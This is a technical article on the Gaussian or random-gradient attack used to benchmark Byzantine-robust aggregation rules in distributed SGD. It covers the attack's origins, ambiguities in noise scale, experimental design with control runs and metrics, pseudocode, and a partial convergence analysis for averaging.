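# The Random Gradient Attack in Distributed Learning: Testing Defences with Gaussian Noise

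## What the random gradient attack is

The random gradient attack tests whether distributed machine learning can work when some of the machines are faulty or hostile. In distributed training, many machines each compute a gradient (the vector of partial derivatives that indicates how to change a model's parameters to reduce its error), and a central server combines these vectors into one update. To run the attack, an experimenter makes some of the machines send vectors of Gaussian noise instead and observes whether the model still learns. Most papers call this the Gaussian attack. It is one of the weakest attacks in the literature, and researchers have used it since 2017 as a first check on proposed defences.

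### One round of training

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model by repeatedly estimating the gradient of the error on a random sample of the data and moving the parameters a small step against it. Distributed SGD divides the estimation among several workers. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual arrangement, in which one server and $n$ workers proceed in synchronous rounds. Round $t$ goes as follows.

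1. The server sends the current parameter vector $x_t$, a list of $d$ numbers, to every worker.
2. Worker $i$ draws a small random sample of training data (a mini-batch), computes the gradient of the error on it, and sends the result $v_i$ to the server.
3. The server waits for the workers' vectors and applies an aggregation rule $F$, a function that turns $n$ vectors into one.
4. The server takes a step of size $\gamma_t$, the learning rate:

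$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \, F(v_1, \dots, v_n)$$

If a worker's vector never arrives, the server puts a vector of zeros in its place.

$F$ is usually the plain average, which works well when the workers are honest. Each honest gradient is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the true gradient. If honest gradients have standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate, the average of $n$ of them has standard deviation $s/\sqrt{n}$.

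This setup is vulnerable because the server never sees the computation behind a vector. The classical remedy in distributed systems is replication, where several machines do the same job and compare answers. Blanchard and colleagues reject it here because making every worker process the same data would remove the saving that distributing the job was meant to provide. The server therefore has little information besides the $n$ vectors themselves, so any defence has to be part of the aggregation rule.

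### Byzantine workers

A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors, and computer scientists now use it for the most general class of fault. Unlike a crashed machine, which goes silent, a Byzantine machine can keep sending messages that look normal.

*Fall of Empires* (2019), the paper on inner product manipulation (an attack that sends a negative multiple of the honest mean), gives a minimal definition of Byzantine workers. An honest worker's vector is the gradient it computed, while a Byzantine worker's vector is written as an asterisk, meaning it can take any value. The number of Byzantine workers, $q$, must be less than half of the total.

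Despite its military name, the term "Byzantine" covers accidental faults as well as deliberate attacks. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network asynchrony, biases in local datasets and attackers who try to compromise the entire system. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) also mentions crashes, computation errors and stalled processes. The survey *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2023) includes nodes with corrupt data, so a worker that runs its code correctly can still be Byzantine if its training examples are mislabelled.

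Proofs in this field assume a worst case in which the Byzantine workers can collude and know both the aggregation rule and what the honest workers are about to send. In Xie and colleagues' version of the model, the set of Byzantine workers can also change from round to round, and the server knows nothing about them except possibly their number.

An experiment cannot cover "anything at all", however, so the experimenter has to choose something specific for the Byzantine workers to send. Gaussian noise is about the simplest choice.

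### The attack itself

In each round, each Byzantine worker ignores its data and sends a vector $b$ whose $d$ coordinates are independent Gaussian draws:

$$b_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad j = 1, \dots, d$$

The experimenter chooses the standard deviation $\sigma$, which is the noise scale. Each Byzantine worker independently draws a new vector every round. A worker that sent the same random vector every round would push the model steadily in one direction, which is a different attack. With new draws, the pushes have no preferred direction, and the damage comes from their size.

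Such a vector carries no information about the learning problem. In high dimensions, its length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and it is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a cosine typically of the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For a model with a million parameters and $\sigma = 200$, the length is about 200,000 and the cosine is typically about 0.001, positive or negative.

The attacker has to know $d$, and nothing else. Even that comes free, since the server sends out a vector of $d$ numbers at the start of every round. The attacker does not need to know:

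- the training data, its own share included;
- the values of the model's parameters;
- the gradients that other workers send;
- the aggregation rule;
- how many other workers are Byzantine, or which ones.

An attacker can pick $\sigma$ blindly, but whether the noise does any harm depends on how $\sigma$ compares with the size and spread of honest gradients. Experimenters generally know that scale or find it by trial before settling on a value, so a benchmark built on the attack usually relies on some information that a blind attacker wouldn't have.

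### Why averaging fails

The case against averaging predates the Gaussian test by some months. In their March 2017 paper Blanchard and colleagues proved that no linear aggregation rule can withstand even one Byzantine worker. Take any rule of the form

$$F(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i v_i$$

with every weight $\lambda_i$ different from zero, and let $U$ be any vector the attacker would like the server to use. Suppose worker $n$ is Byzantine. It sends

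$$v_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n} U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n} v_i$$

When the attacker's vector is multiplied by $\lambda_n$ and added to the other terms, the honest contributions cancel and $F = U$, which completes the proof. In a plain average, every $\lambda_i$ equals $1/n$. With a single parameter and 20 workers, of whom 19 honestly report a gradient of 1, an attacker who wants the server to use −1 sends −39, and the average is (19 − 39)/20 = −1. The server could defend itself by setting the attacker's weight to zero, but it would have to know which worker is the attacker.

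The attacker in this proof needs to know every honest vector exactly. A random gradient attacker knows none of them and cannot steer the average toward a chosen value, but it can drown out the honest gradients with noise. If $q$ of $n$ workers send independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, the noise in each coordinate of the average has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{q}/n$. One Byzantine worker among 20, with $\sigma = 200$, contributes noise of standard deviation 10 to every coordinate. At a learning rate of 0.1, this moves every parameter by about 1 in a random direction each round, while most neural network weights are much smaller than 1. Six such workers raise the typical jump to about 2.4.

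The noise has mean zero, so the expected update is the true gradient shrunk by the factor $(n-q)/n$, which still points in the right direction. But training follows the actual updates, and each of these is almost entirely noise. In the experiments in *Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), a single worker sending Gaussian noise was enough to make plain averaging "devastating" for the model.

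### Where the test came from

The March 2017 paper was entirely theoretical. Besides the result on linear rules, it proposed Krum, a rule that selects the vector closest to its nearest neighbours. *Brief Announcement*, a short conference paper by the same four authors, restated both results in July 2017, again without experiments. The version for the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) that December added experiments.

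The same four researchers describe the test in detail in a patent application on Krum, *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*, filed on 29 November 2017 and published in 2020. In the test, 20 workers train a small neural network to filter spam, and each honest worker uses a mini-batch of only three examples. The Byzantine third of the workers send Gaussian vectors with mean zero and standard deviation 200. The inventors call this behaviour "Gaussian Byzantine" and describe it as "rather mild". They chose 200 because it was high enough "to break averaging strategies".

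That last passage gives 200 as the variance, whereas the main description gives it as the standard deviation. The difference matters to anyone repeating the experiment, because a variance of 200 would mean $\sigma \approx 14$, a much weaker attack. Later papers that reuse the number take it as the standard deviation.

In the published NIPS reviews of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), two reviewers criticised the experiments. One pointed out that the datasets were small enough for a single machine, so the tests served "more as a simulation or benchmark" than as evidence about the settings in which people would use Krum. The other thought that a third of the workers was an extremely high failure rate. Both complaints are fair up to a point, although the Gaussian test did later become more or less the benchmark that the first reviewer described.

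The attack's lasting name, the "Gaussian attack", comes from Xie and colleagues. In 2018 they proposed several aggregation rules based on the median and tested them against noise with mean zero and standard deviation 200 from 6 of 20 workers. In their introduction, they class it among the "weaker attacks" and remark that such attackers need no information from the workers. *Phocas* (2018) repeats the experiment with the same noise and the same numbers of workers, an early sign that the test was becoming standard.

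### One name, several attacks

"Gaussian attack" is still the usual name. It appears in *RSA* (2018), a paper on training with data that differ from worker to worker, and in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026). None of the three uses the phrase "random gradient attack", which is best read as a plain description of what the server receives, a random vector instead of a gradient. There is no good reason to credit the phrase to any particular author.

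The attack also has other names. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* (2021) uses "random Gaussian attack". *SENTINEL* (2026), which deals with models split into successive stages across machines, uses "random value attack" for values drawn from a standard normal distribution. It also describes a "bias addition attack", in which the attacker adds Gaussian noise to the true vector. This is a different attack, because the vector still contains the honest signal.

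A more serious problem is that the same name can refer to different attacks. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* includes runs in which the noise has a mean of −100,000,000 and a standard deviation of at most 200, so the attacker is in effect sending a huge constant. In *Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games* (2025), the Gaussian attack centres its noise on a weighted mean of the honest neighbours' messages. The attacker must know those messages, whereas the basic attack is attractive because it does not require that knowledge. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error* (2023), where there is no server, the Byzantine machines send their neighbours random models instead of random gradients.

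| Source | Name used | What the Byzantine machine sends |
|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | Gaussian Byzantine | mean 0, σ = 200 |
| Xie and colleagues | Gaussian attack | mean 0, σ = 200 |
| *RSA* | Gaussian attacks | mean 0, σ = 10,000 |
| *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks* | random Gaussian attack | mean 0 or −100,000,000; σ = 0.1, 1 or 200 |
| *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization* | Gaussian attacks | a random model, mean 0, σ = 100 |
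| *Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking* | Gaussian attack | noise around the honest neighbours' weighted mean |
| *SENTINEL* | random value attack | mean 0, σ = 1 |
| *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* | Gaussian attack | mean 0, σ = 1 |
| *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* | Gaussian attack | N(0, 10), so σ ≈ 3.2 if 10 is the variance |

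Even among the zero-mean versions, the noise scale $\sigma$ ranges from 0.1 to 10,000, so a claim that a rule "withstands the Gaussian attack" means little without the value of $\sigma$.

### Why experimenters adopted it

Researchers use the attack in large part because it is convenient. It takes one call to a random number generator, and a simulated Byzantine worker does less computing than an honest one because it skips the gradient. A Little Is Enough, an attack that shifts the mean of the honest gradients by a small multiple of their standard deviation, takes more work to simulate. The experimenter has to collect the honest gradients in every round and compute both statistics, and *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* also searches for the most damaging shift.

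The attack is also easy to reproduce. Given the mean, $\sigma$, $q$ and $n$, another group can write the same attack in a line of code, with nothing to tune against the particular defence. To manage its randomness, Xie and colleagues simply gave every aggregation rule the same set of random seeds and averaged over ten repetitions.

The random gradient attack also requires no knowledge of the honest workers' gradients. Stronger attacks often assume access to these gradients, which Xie and colleagues concede "can be difficult in practice" to obtain. A defender who fails against an omniscient attack (one built from the honest gradients) can argue that no real adversary would know so much, but that argument doesn't excuse a failure against random noise.

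The resemblance to real machine faults is an appealing but weaker reason. A worker that sends the contents of a corrupted memory buffer would produce something like a random vector, though hardly a Gaussian one. Many other Byzantine faults look quite different. A stalled worker sends nothing or an outdated gradient, and a worker with biased data sends a well-formed gradient for the wrong problem. For a more realistic scenario, Xie and colleagues flipped four particular bits in individual numbers and left the rest of each gradient unchanged.

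The most important reason is probably that the attack breaks plain averaging. A benchmark needs a baseline that fails so that a robust rule's advantage can be seen, and averaging fails reliably and visibly when $\sigma$ is large enough. But this is an easy test to pass. Xie and colleagues included the medoid, the worker's vector with the smallest total distance to all the others, which is known not to be Byzantine-resilient. It still kept learning under the Gaussian attack, which they attributed to the attack being too weak.

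## Setting up the test

A complete test involves about a dozen choices besides the attack itself, and some of them can decide the result. The two most important are the size of the noise relative to honest gradients and the control runs, which show whether the attack did any damage.

### The centre of the noise and who shares it

The noise usually has mean zero, which is the better default. Some experimenters instead centre it on the average of the honest gradients, for example with a variance of 30 in each coordinate. This makes the attack omniscient but adds very little to its strength. If $g$ is the true gradient, a zero-mean noise vector lies at a squared distance of about $\lVert g \rVert^2 + d\sigma^2$ from it, and a vector centred on the honest average at about $d\sigma^2$. The centre therefore matters only when $\sigma$ is no larger than about $\lVert g \rVert/\sqrt{d}$, the typical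 size of one coordinate of the gradient. For a model with a million parameters and a gradient of length 1, that is 0.001. A variance of 30 means $\sigma \approx 5.5$, which makes the two versions practically the same attack. When $\sigma$ is very small, the centred version is weaker, because the attacker sends the server a good estimate of the gradient.

The Byzantine workers can draw their vectors independently or all send the same draw. To share a draw, they must agree on a random seed, but they still need no knowledge of the data or of the honest workers. Under plain averaging, sharing raises the noise in each coordinate from $\sigma\sqrt{q}/n$ to $\sigma q/n$. With 6 Byzantine workers among 20 and $\sigma = 200$, the noise rises from 24 to 60. Identical vectors are also at zero distance from one another, which could matter for a rule like Krum that scores each vector by the distance to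 its neighbours. Xie and colleagues specify independent vectors, so a test meant to be comparable with earlier work should use them too. Adding a second run with a shared draw takes very little extra work.

A shared draw is easy to produce by accident. If every simulated worker starts its random number generator from the same seed, all the Byzantine workers send the same vector. Resetting the generator each round is worse, because the attack then pushes in the same direction every time. Giving honest workers the same seed can also make those with access to the same data pick identical mini-batches. Their gradients then agree perfectly, which makes the test unrealistically easy for any robust rule.

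### Two meanings of 200

Most, but not all, papers that reuse the 200 from the first experiments treat it as a standard deviation. *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) describes the attack as a Gaussian vector with "mean 0, covariance 200" and credits it to the paper that introduced Krum. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* gives 200 as a standard deviation in its general description of the attack, but as a variance in its experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes.

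If 200 is the variance rather than the standard deviation, the noise is about 14 times smaller. Whether this changes the result depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Xie and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 500 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1, and on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 rounds at 0.0005. If the server averages the gradients, 6 of 20 workers are Byzantine, and only the noise moves the parameters, each parameter makes a random walk. Its typical displacement by the end of training is the typical displacement per round times the square root of the number of rounds.

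| Training settings | σ = 200 | σ = 14.1 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (rate 0.1, 500 rounds) | 55 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (rate 0.0005, 4,000 rounds) | 0.77 | 0.05 |

On MNIST, both displacements are much larger than a typical weight and ruin the model. On CIFAR-10, the smaller one moves a typical weight by about 0.05, which might leave the network partly working. Anyone who repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment with the wrong reading could therefore conclude that plain averaging is much more robust than it is.

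The ambiguity does not affect Regatti and colleagues' experiments. To avoid numerical overflow, they rescale every worker's vector to a fixed length before aggregating, and a rescaled Gaussian vector has the same distribution whatever $\sigma$ was. But rescaling also makes the attack much weaker. They set the length to 5 for plain averaging, so with 3 noise vectors among 8 workers, the noise in the average has a length of about 1.1, while the honest part can reach 3.1 if the honest gradients agree. Averaging may well still work under these conditions, in which case it can no longer serve as the baseline that fails.

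The table lists the scales as the papers print them, with the standard deviation each one implies.

| Source | Scale as printed | σ | Workers (Byzantine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | standard deviation 200 | 200 | 20 (6) |
| *RSA* | N(0, g²) with g = 10,000 | 10,000 | 20 (4 or 8) |
| *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks*, general description | standard deviation 0.1, 1 or 200 | 0.1, 1 or 200 | 50 (number varied) |
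| *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks*, CIFAR-10 | variance 200 | 14 | 50 (20, 22 or 24) |
| Regatti and colleagues | covariance 200 | 14, before rescaling | 8 (3 or 6) |
| *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* | N(0, 10) | 3.2 or 10 | 10% or 20% Byzantine |

*RSA* has the least ambiguous notation. It writes the distribution as N(0, g²) and then gives g, so it is clear whether 10,000 is the standard deviation or the variance. In N(0, 10), the 10 could be either.

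### Scaling the noise to the honest gradients

Even an unambiguous $\sigma$ is hard to interpret without the honest spread $s$, the standard deviation per coordinate of honest gradients around the true gradient. For example, $\sigma = 200$ is 20,000 times the spread if $s = 0.01$, but only 20 times if $s = 10$. The useful number is therefore the ratio $\sigma/s$.

To measure $s$, run the training without an attack, stop at some round, and collect the gradients $v_1, \dots, v_h$ of the $h$ honest workers at the same parameters. With $\bar v$ as their average,

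$$s^2 = \frac{1}{d\,(h-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{h} \lVert v_i - \bar v \rVert^2$$

The sum runs over all workers and all $d$ coordinates, so a single round with 20 workers usually gives a stable value. There are three complications.

- The spread changes during training. It is worth measuring $s$ at the start and at a few later points, fixing $\sigma$ by the first value and reporting the rest. An attacker who rescaled the noise every round would have to follow the honest gradients.
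- $s$ is an average over coordinates, and layers of a neural network can differ widely. Noise at ten times the overall spread may be far above the spread in one layer and below it in another. For a rule that works coordinate by coordinate, such as a median, the spread of each layer is more informative.
- With heterogeneous data the formula mixes sampling noise with real differences between workers. To separate them, have one worker compute gradients on several mini-batches at the same parameters and apply the formula to those.

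A sweep over $\sigma/s$ should then cover several orders of magnitude, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 100 and 1,000. Under plain averaging with 6 Byzantine workers among 20, the average at $\sigma = s$ is exactly as noisy as it would be without an attack, but the gradient in it shrinks to 70% of its proper length. At $\sigma = 10s$ the variance of the average is 31 times the attack-free value, roughly as if every worker had cut its mini-batch to a thirtieth, and at $\sigma = 100s$ it is 3,000 times that value.

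The low end of the sweep is useful even though averaging passes there too. When the noise is no larger than the spread of the honest vectors, a noise vector can lie closer to the honest vectors than they lie to one another, and some rules then select the noise. Large noise is in that sense the easier test for a rule that discards distant vectors, and experiments that use only $\sigma = 200$ omit the harder range.

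*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* instead uses a line search to find the attack scale with the largest impact. This gives the worst case for each rule in a single number, which suits a paper that compares many rules under many attacks. A sweep takes more runs but also shows the noise scale at which a rule's performance starts to drop, which a reader with a different model or batch size will need to know. Including $\sigma = 200$ in the sweep also allows comparison with older results.

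### Workers and what the rule knows about them

It is nearly conventional to test with 20 workers, about a third of them Byzantine. A NIPS reviewer of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues objected to so high a share, but conceded in the final evaluation that it is a standard test case in distributed computing generally. Running at least two values of $q$, the number of Byzantine workers, addresses both views. A single Byzantine worker is the more plausible fault in a well-run cluster, while the larger value tests the rule near its limit. Krum, for example, requires $2q + 2 < n$, which allows at most 8 Byzantine workers among 20.

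Many rules also take $q$ as an input, and the value the server assumes can differ from the true one. Krum uses $q$ to decide how many neighbours count towards a vector's score. The "mean around median" rule that Xie and colleagues propose averages, in each coordinate, the $n - q$ values nearest to the median. The plain median does not need $q$. In an experiment, it is easy to give the rule the true $q$, but a real server would not know it. A reviewer of Blanchard and colleagues objected to this in the experiment on Multi-Krum, a variant that averages $m$ selected vectors. The experiment set $m$ to the number of honest workers. The reviewer called this "a strongly omniscient choice" and asked to see other values of $m$.

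A fair test therefore includes some runs in which the rule is given the wrong number of Byzantine workers. An overestimate makes the rule discard honest gradients. Xie and colleagues set $q$ to 8, the largest value Krum allows, when they tested attacks that corrupt scattered coordinates, and they suspected that this inaccurate value was why mean around median did slightly worse in one of those tests. An underestimate is more dangerous, because a rule set for 2 Byzantine workers may have to include some of the noise when there are 6. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* avoids the need for an estimate by always assuming the maximum, just under half of the workers that respond in time.

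### Data, batch size and length of training

The NIPS reviewers did not object to the noise, but they made several complaints about the rest of the design. The datasets were MNIST, with 60,000 training examples, and Spambase, with 4,601 emails. One reviewer suggested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation as the next step. Small datasets have remained common. For example, *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* uses logistic regression on MNIST in 2026. Using a small dataset is defensible for this attack, which does not depend on the data, and a small model allows many more repetitions. But a claim about training large networks needs at least one experiment on a larger network.

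Small models can also mask an attack's effect. In *RSA*, plain averaging kept working under an attack that sends the same constant in every coordinate, because the model was softmax regression. Softmax regression turns one score per class into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Gaussian noise does not cancel out this way, but one should still check that an attack harms the model in use.

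Batch size deserves more thought than it usually gets, because the spread of the honest gradients shrinks with the square root of the batch size. A reviewer asked Blanchard and colleagues why honest workers used mini-batches of only three examples and called the choice apparently arbitrary. Gradients from batches of 3 have about 3.3 times the spread of gradients from batches of 32, so the same $\sigma$ is a relatively weaker attack, but the rule also has noisier honest vectors to work with.

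In Xie and colleagues' version, Krum's guarantee holds only if the true gradient $g$ is longer than $\eta s \sqrt{d}$, where $\eta$ depends on $n$ and $q$. For 20 workers, 6 of them Byzantine, $\eta$ is about 14.4. If $s\sqrt{d}$ equals the length of the gradient at a batch size of 32, satisfying the condition takes a batch of about 6,700. The gradient also gets shorter as training converges, so a fixed batch size that satisfies the condition early on may not do so later. Reporting $s\sqrt{d}/\lVert g \rVert$ with the results lets readers see whether the guarantee applied during the test. It usually won't, which is fine as long as the result isn't presented as confirming the theorem.

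The learning rate should be tuned on runs without an attack. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* does this. In *RSA*, by contrast, the step sizes of the competing rules are "all hand-tuned to the best", and the proposed method's initial step size changes with the attack, from 0.003 without an attack to 0.002 under Gaussian noise and 0.001 under the constant-value attack. A real defender does not know which attack is coming and cannot choose the step size accordingly. Each rule should get the same tuning effort, and its settings should then stay fixed.

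A simple way to choose the number of rounds is to train until the attack-free average has levelled off, then give every rule at least that many rounds. In one experiment, Blanchard and colleagues reported the error at round 500. A reviewer pointed out that, at a batch size of 100, this amounts to 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST, and asked for results closer to convergence. This count includes only one worker's batches, which is right for Krum because each of its updates uses a single worker's gradient. An average over $n$ workers uses $n$ times as many examples in the same number of rounds. Stopping early therefore puts rules that select one vector at a disadvantage, and it may also miss failures that appear only when the honest gradients have become short.

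### Random seeds

Both the training and the attack are random, so a single run is weak evidence. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* reports means and standard deviations over 20 repetitions for its experiment on real data. The accuracies of its two robust rules differ by 0.0005, but the standard deviations are around 0.002, so the difference could be due to chance.

The same paper runs both rules on the same realisation of the attack. Random gradients are especially well suited to this because the noise doesn't depend on the model or the honest gradients, so every rule can face exactly the same Byzantine vectors in every round. This isn't possible with an omniscient attack, whose vectors depend on the honest gradients, because those gradients diverge as soon as two rules produce different updates. If the data and the noise have separate random number generators, the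 attack-free runs also use the same mini-batches as the attacked ones, and any difference between them comes from the attack.

### Control runs

An accuracy of 92% under attack could mean that the rule works well, that the attack was harmless, or that the rule loses five points even without an attack. Three control runs distinguish between these explanations.

*Averaging without an attack* shows what the model can achieve. If this run performs badly, something is wrong with the training itself.

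*Averaging under attack* is the baseline that has to fail. If the model still learns with averaging, $\sigma$ is too small or the server is rescaling the vectors. In a sweep, the model will still learn at the lowest values of $\sigma/s$. The interesting outcome there is instead a robust rule that does worse than averaging.

*The robust rule without an attack* shows how much accuracy the defence loses when there are no Byzantine workers. This loss was the NIPS reviewers' most persistent complaint. One noticed that Krum had a higher error than averaging in this case and asked whether the increase was bounded. Another voted against the paper largely for this reason, arguing that nobody would accept lower accuracy all the time to guard against a rare attack. The rule must assume the same $q$ here as in the attacked run. Krum with $q = 0$ uses more neighbours than Krum with $q = 6$, so it is a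 slightly different rule and may lose a different amount of accuracy.

A useful fourth run averages only the honest workers' gradients. Even a rule that identified every Byzantine worker would have only 14 of 20 gradients left, and its update would have about 20% more noise than the attack-free average. Regatti and colleagues use this run as their baseline, reasoning that no rule that only filters out bad workers can do better. The gap between the robust rule and this baseline is then due to the rule, while the gap between the baseline and the attack-free average is due to the missing workers.

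One can also compare a rule that selects one vector per round with training on a single honest worker alone. If the rule does no better, the other 19 machines provided only protection against attack.

### What to measure

**Final accuracy** on held-out data is the number most papers report. For ten classes, ordinary (top-1) accuracy is the most informative version, and random guessing scores 10%. Xie and colleagues use top-3 accuracy for CIFAR-10, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the model's first three guesses. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* also gives top-5 results. Random guessing scores 30% on top-3 and 50% on top-5, so damage looks smaller. Runs that overflow should stay in the results at chance accuracy, with a note of the round in which they failed, because dropping them would make the rule look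 better than it is.

**Speed of convergence** can distinguish rules that reach the same final accuracy. One measure is the number of rounds a rule needs to reach, say, 95% of the final accuracy of the attack-free average. This count leaves out the computation time within each round. Krum, for example, compares every pair of vectors, so its running time grows with $n^2 d$. *RSA* therefore reports running times separately, over 5,000 rounds.

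**How often a Byzantine vector gets through** shows why a rule fails. For Krum, this is the share of rounds in which the selected vector came from a Byzantine worker. Random selection would give a share of $q/n$, or 30% for 6 Byzantine workers in 20. For a median, it is the share of coordinates in which the chosen value came from a Byzantine worker, and for a weighted average, the share of the total weight given to Byzantine vectors. These shares mean little without the noise scale. If Krum selects a vector with $\sigma = 200$ once in 500 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1, that step moves every parameter by about 20 and destroys the model. If $\sigma$ is a tenth of the honest spread, the rule can select Byzantine vectors in most rounds, but they are so close to zero that the model hardly moves and training stalls without any visible accident.

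**Distance from the honest mean** combines the two effects. A real server could not compute it, but in a simulation the experimenter knows who is honest. To make the distance comparable between models, divide it by the honest workers' own scatter:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert F(v_1, \dots, v_n) - \bar v_H \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n-q} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert v_i - \bar v_H \rVert^2}$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest workers and $\bar v_H$ is the average of their gradients. The honest average scores 0, and a rule that returns one honest vector at random scores 1 on average. With 6 Byzantine workers among 20, plain averaging scores about 1.6 from the noise alone at $\sigma = 10s$ and about 160 at $\sigma = 100s$.

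This ratio can also be compared with theoretical bounds. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* uses a standard definition in which a rule is robust if $\rho$ never exceeds some constant $\nu$, for any $n$ vectors and any choice of $n - q$ honest ones. For the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors), the paper lists $\nu = 4\left(1 + \frac{q}{n-2q}\right)^2$, which is 12.25 for 6 in 20. No rule can have a constant below $\frac{q}{n-2q}$, or 0.75 here. A measured $\rho$ is therefore a lower bound on a rule's constant, but it can't show that the constant is small, because another attack might produce a higher value. Measuring $\rho$ also helps check the code, since an implementation of the geometric median that gives $\rho = 40$ with the correct $q$ has a bug or stopped its approximation too early.

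### Software

Aggregation rules and stronger attacks are easier to get wrong than the noise itself, so libraries are more useful for them. ByzFL, Blades and FedMLSecurity all simulate attacks on federated learning, a form of distributed training in which the data stay with the workers. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* uses ByzFL for its experiments.

Before relying on the defaults of a library's noise attack, an experimenter should check whether the noise is Gaussian with mean zero, whether the workers draw it independently, and whether the scale parameter is a standard deviation. The default scale may not suit the test, because the right value depends on $s$.

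It is easy to confuse a standard deviation of 200 with a variance of 200 in code. NumPy's `normal` takes a standard deviation, so passing it 200 gives $\sigma = 200$. `multivariate_normal` takes a covariance matrix, so passing it 200 times the identity matrix gives $\sigma \approx 14$, and for a large model that matrix is too large to store. The safest method is to draw standard normal numbers and multiply them by $\sigma$.

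### A complete test

The following pseudocode combines these choices for 20 workers that sample from the same data. `F` is the rule under test. With ten seeds, the test requires 330 training runs after tuning, which is manageable for a small model. For a large model, it is better to cut the sweep to three or four noise scales before cutting any controls.

```
n      = 20
ratios = [0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 100, 1000]      # sigma / s

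# Preparation, without any attack
tune the learning rate of the average and of F separately
T = rounds until the average levels off
s = honest spread at the first round          # also record it later on

function run(rule, q, q_told, sigma, seed):
    x   = initial parameters from seed
    byz = q workers chosen at random from seed
    give each worker its own data generator and noise generator
    for t = 1 to T:
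        for each worker i:
            if i in byz:  v[i] = sigma * standard_normal(d)
            else:         v[i] = gradient at x on a new mini-batch
        u = rule(v, q_told)
        record rho, and the share of u that comes from byz
        x = x - learning_rate[rule] * u
        if x is not finite: record t, score as chance, stop
        at regular intervals: record test accuracy
    return all records

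for seed in 1 to 10:
    run(average, 0, 0, 0, seed)               # what the model can do
    for q in [1, 6]:
        run(average of n - q honest workers)  # perfect filtering, same seed
        run(F, 0, q, 0, seed)                 # price of protection
        for c in ratios:
            run(average, q, q, c * s, seed)   # does the attack hurt?
            run(F, q, q, c * s, seed)         # the test itself

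report the mean and standard deviation over seeds,
with n, q, q_told, sigma, s, batch size, learning rates and T
```

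## How each aggregation rule responds to random gradients

A rule's response depends largely on two ratios. The first, $\sigma/s$, compares the attack's noise scale with the spread of the honest gradients and determines whether the random vectors stand out. The second, $\lVert g \rVert/(s\sqrt{d})$, compares the length of the true gradient with the total noise in one honest gradient. This second ratio usually falls during training, because the gradient shrinks while the sampling noise remains. Most published tests use a very large $\sigma$, which nearly every robust rule handles well. When $\sigma$ is very small, the ranking changes, and several robust rules do worse than plain averaging.

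The calculations below treat an honest vector as $g$ plus independent noise of standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate. The running example uses $n = 20$ and $q = 6$, with $d = 100{,}000$ where the dimension matters. Figures without a named source come from applying the rules' definitions to this model, not from published results. Real gradients have correlated coordinates and a different spread in each layer, so the thresholds are approximate.

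### Averaging

With plain averaging, the expected update is the true gradient scaled by $(n-q)/n$, and the random vectors add noise of length about $\sigma\sqrt{qd}/n$. In the running example with $\sigma = 200$, that length is about 7,750, while a typical gradient might have a length of 1.

The attack adds variance but no bias in direction, and the shrinkage to 70% has the same effect as a learning rate 30% lower. Whether the variance is fatal depends on the step size, as the descent inequality shows. *Phocas* states it for a loss $Q$ that is $L$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved:

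$$Q(y) \le Q(x) + \langle \nabla Q(x),\, y - x \rangle + \frac{L}{2} \lVert y - x \rVert^2$$

Let $y$ be the next parameter vector, $x_t - \gamma F$. Write $a = (n-q)/n$ for the shrinkage and $N = d\,\big((n-q)s^2 + q\sigma^2\big)/n^2$ for the total variance of the average. Taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Q(x_{t+1})] \le Q(x_t) - \gamma a \lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{L\gamma^2}{2}\left(a^2 \lVert g \rVert^2 + N\right)$$

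Progress is proportional to $\gamma$ and damage to $\gamma^2$. If $\gamma \le 1/(aL)$, summing over $T$ rounds leads to

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla Q(x_t) \rVert^2 \le \frac{2\,(Q(x_0) - Q^*)}{a\gamma T} + \frac{L\gamma N}{a}$$

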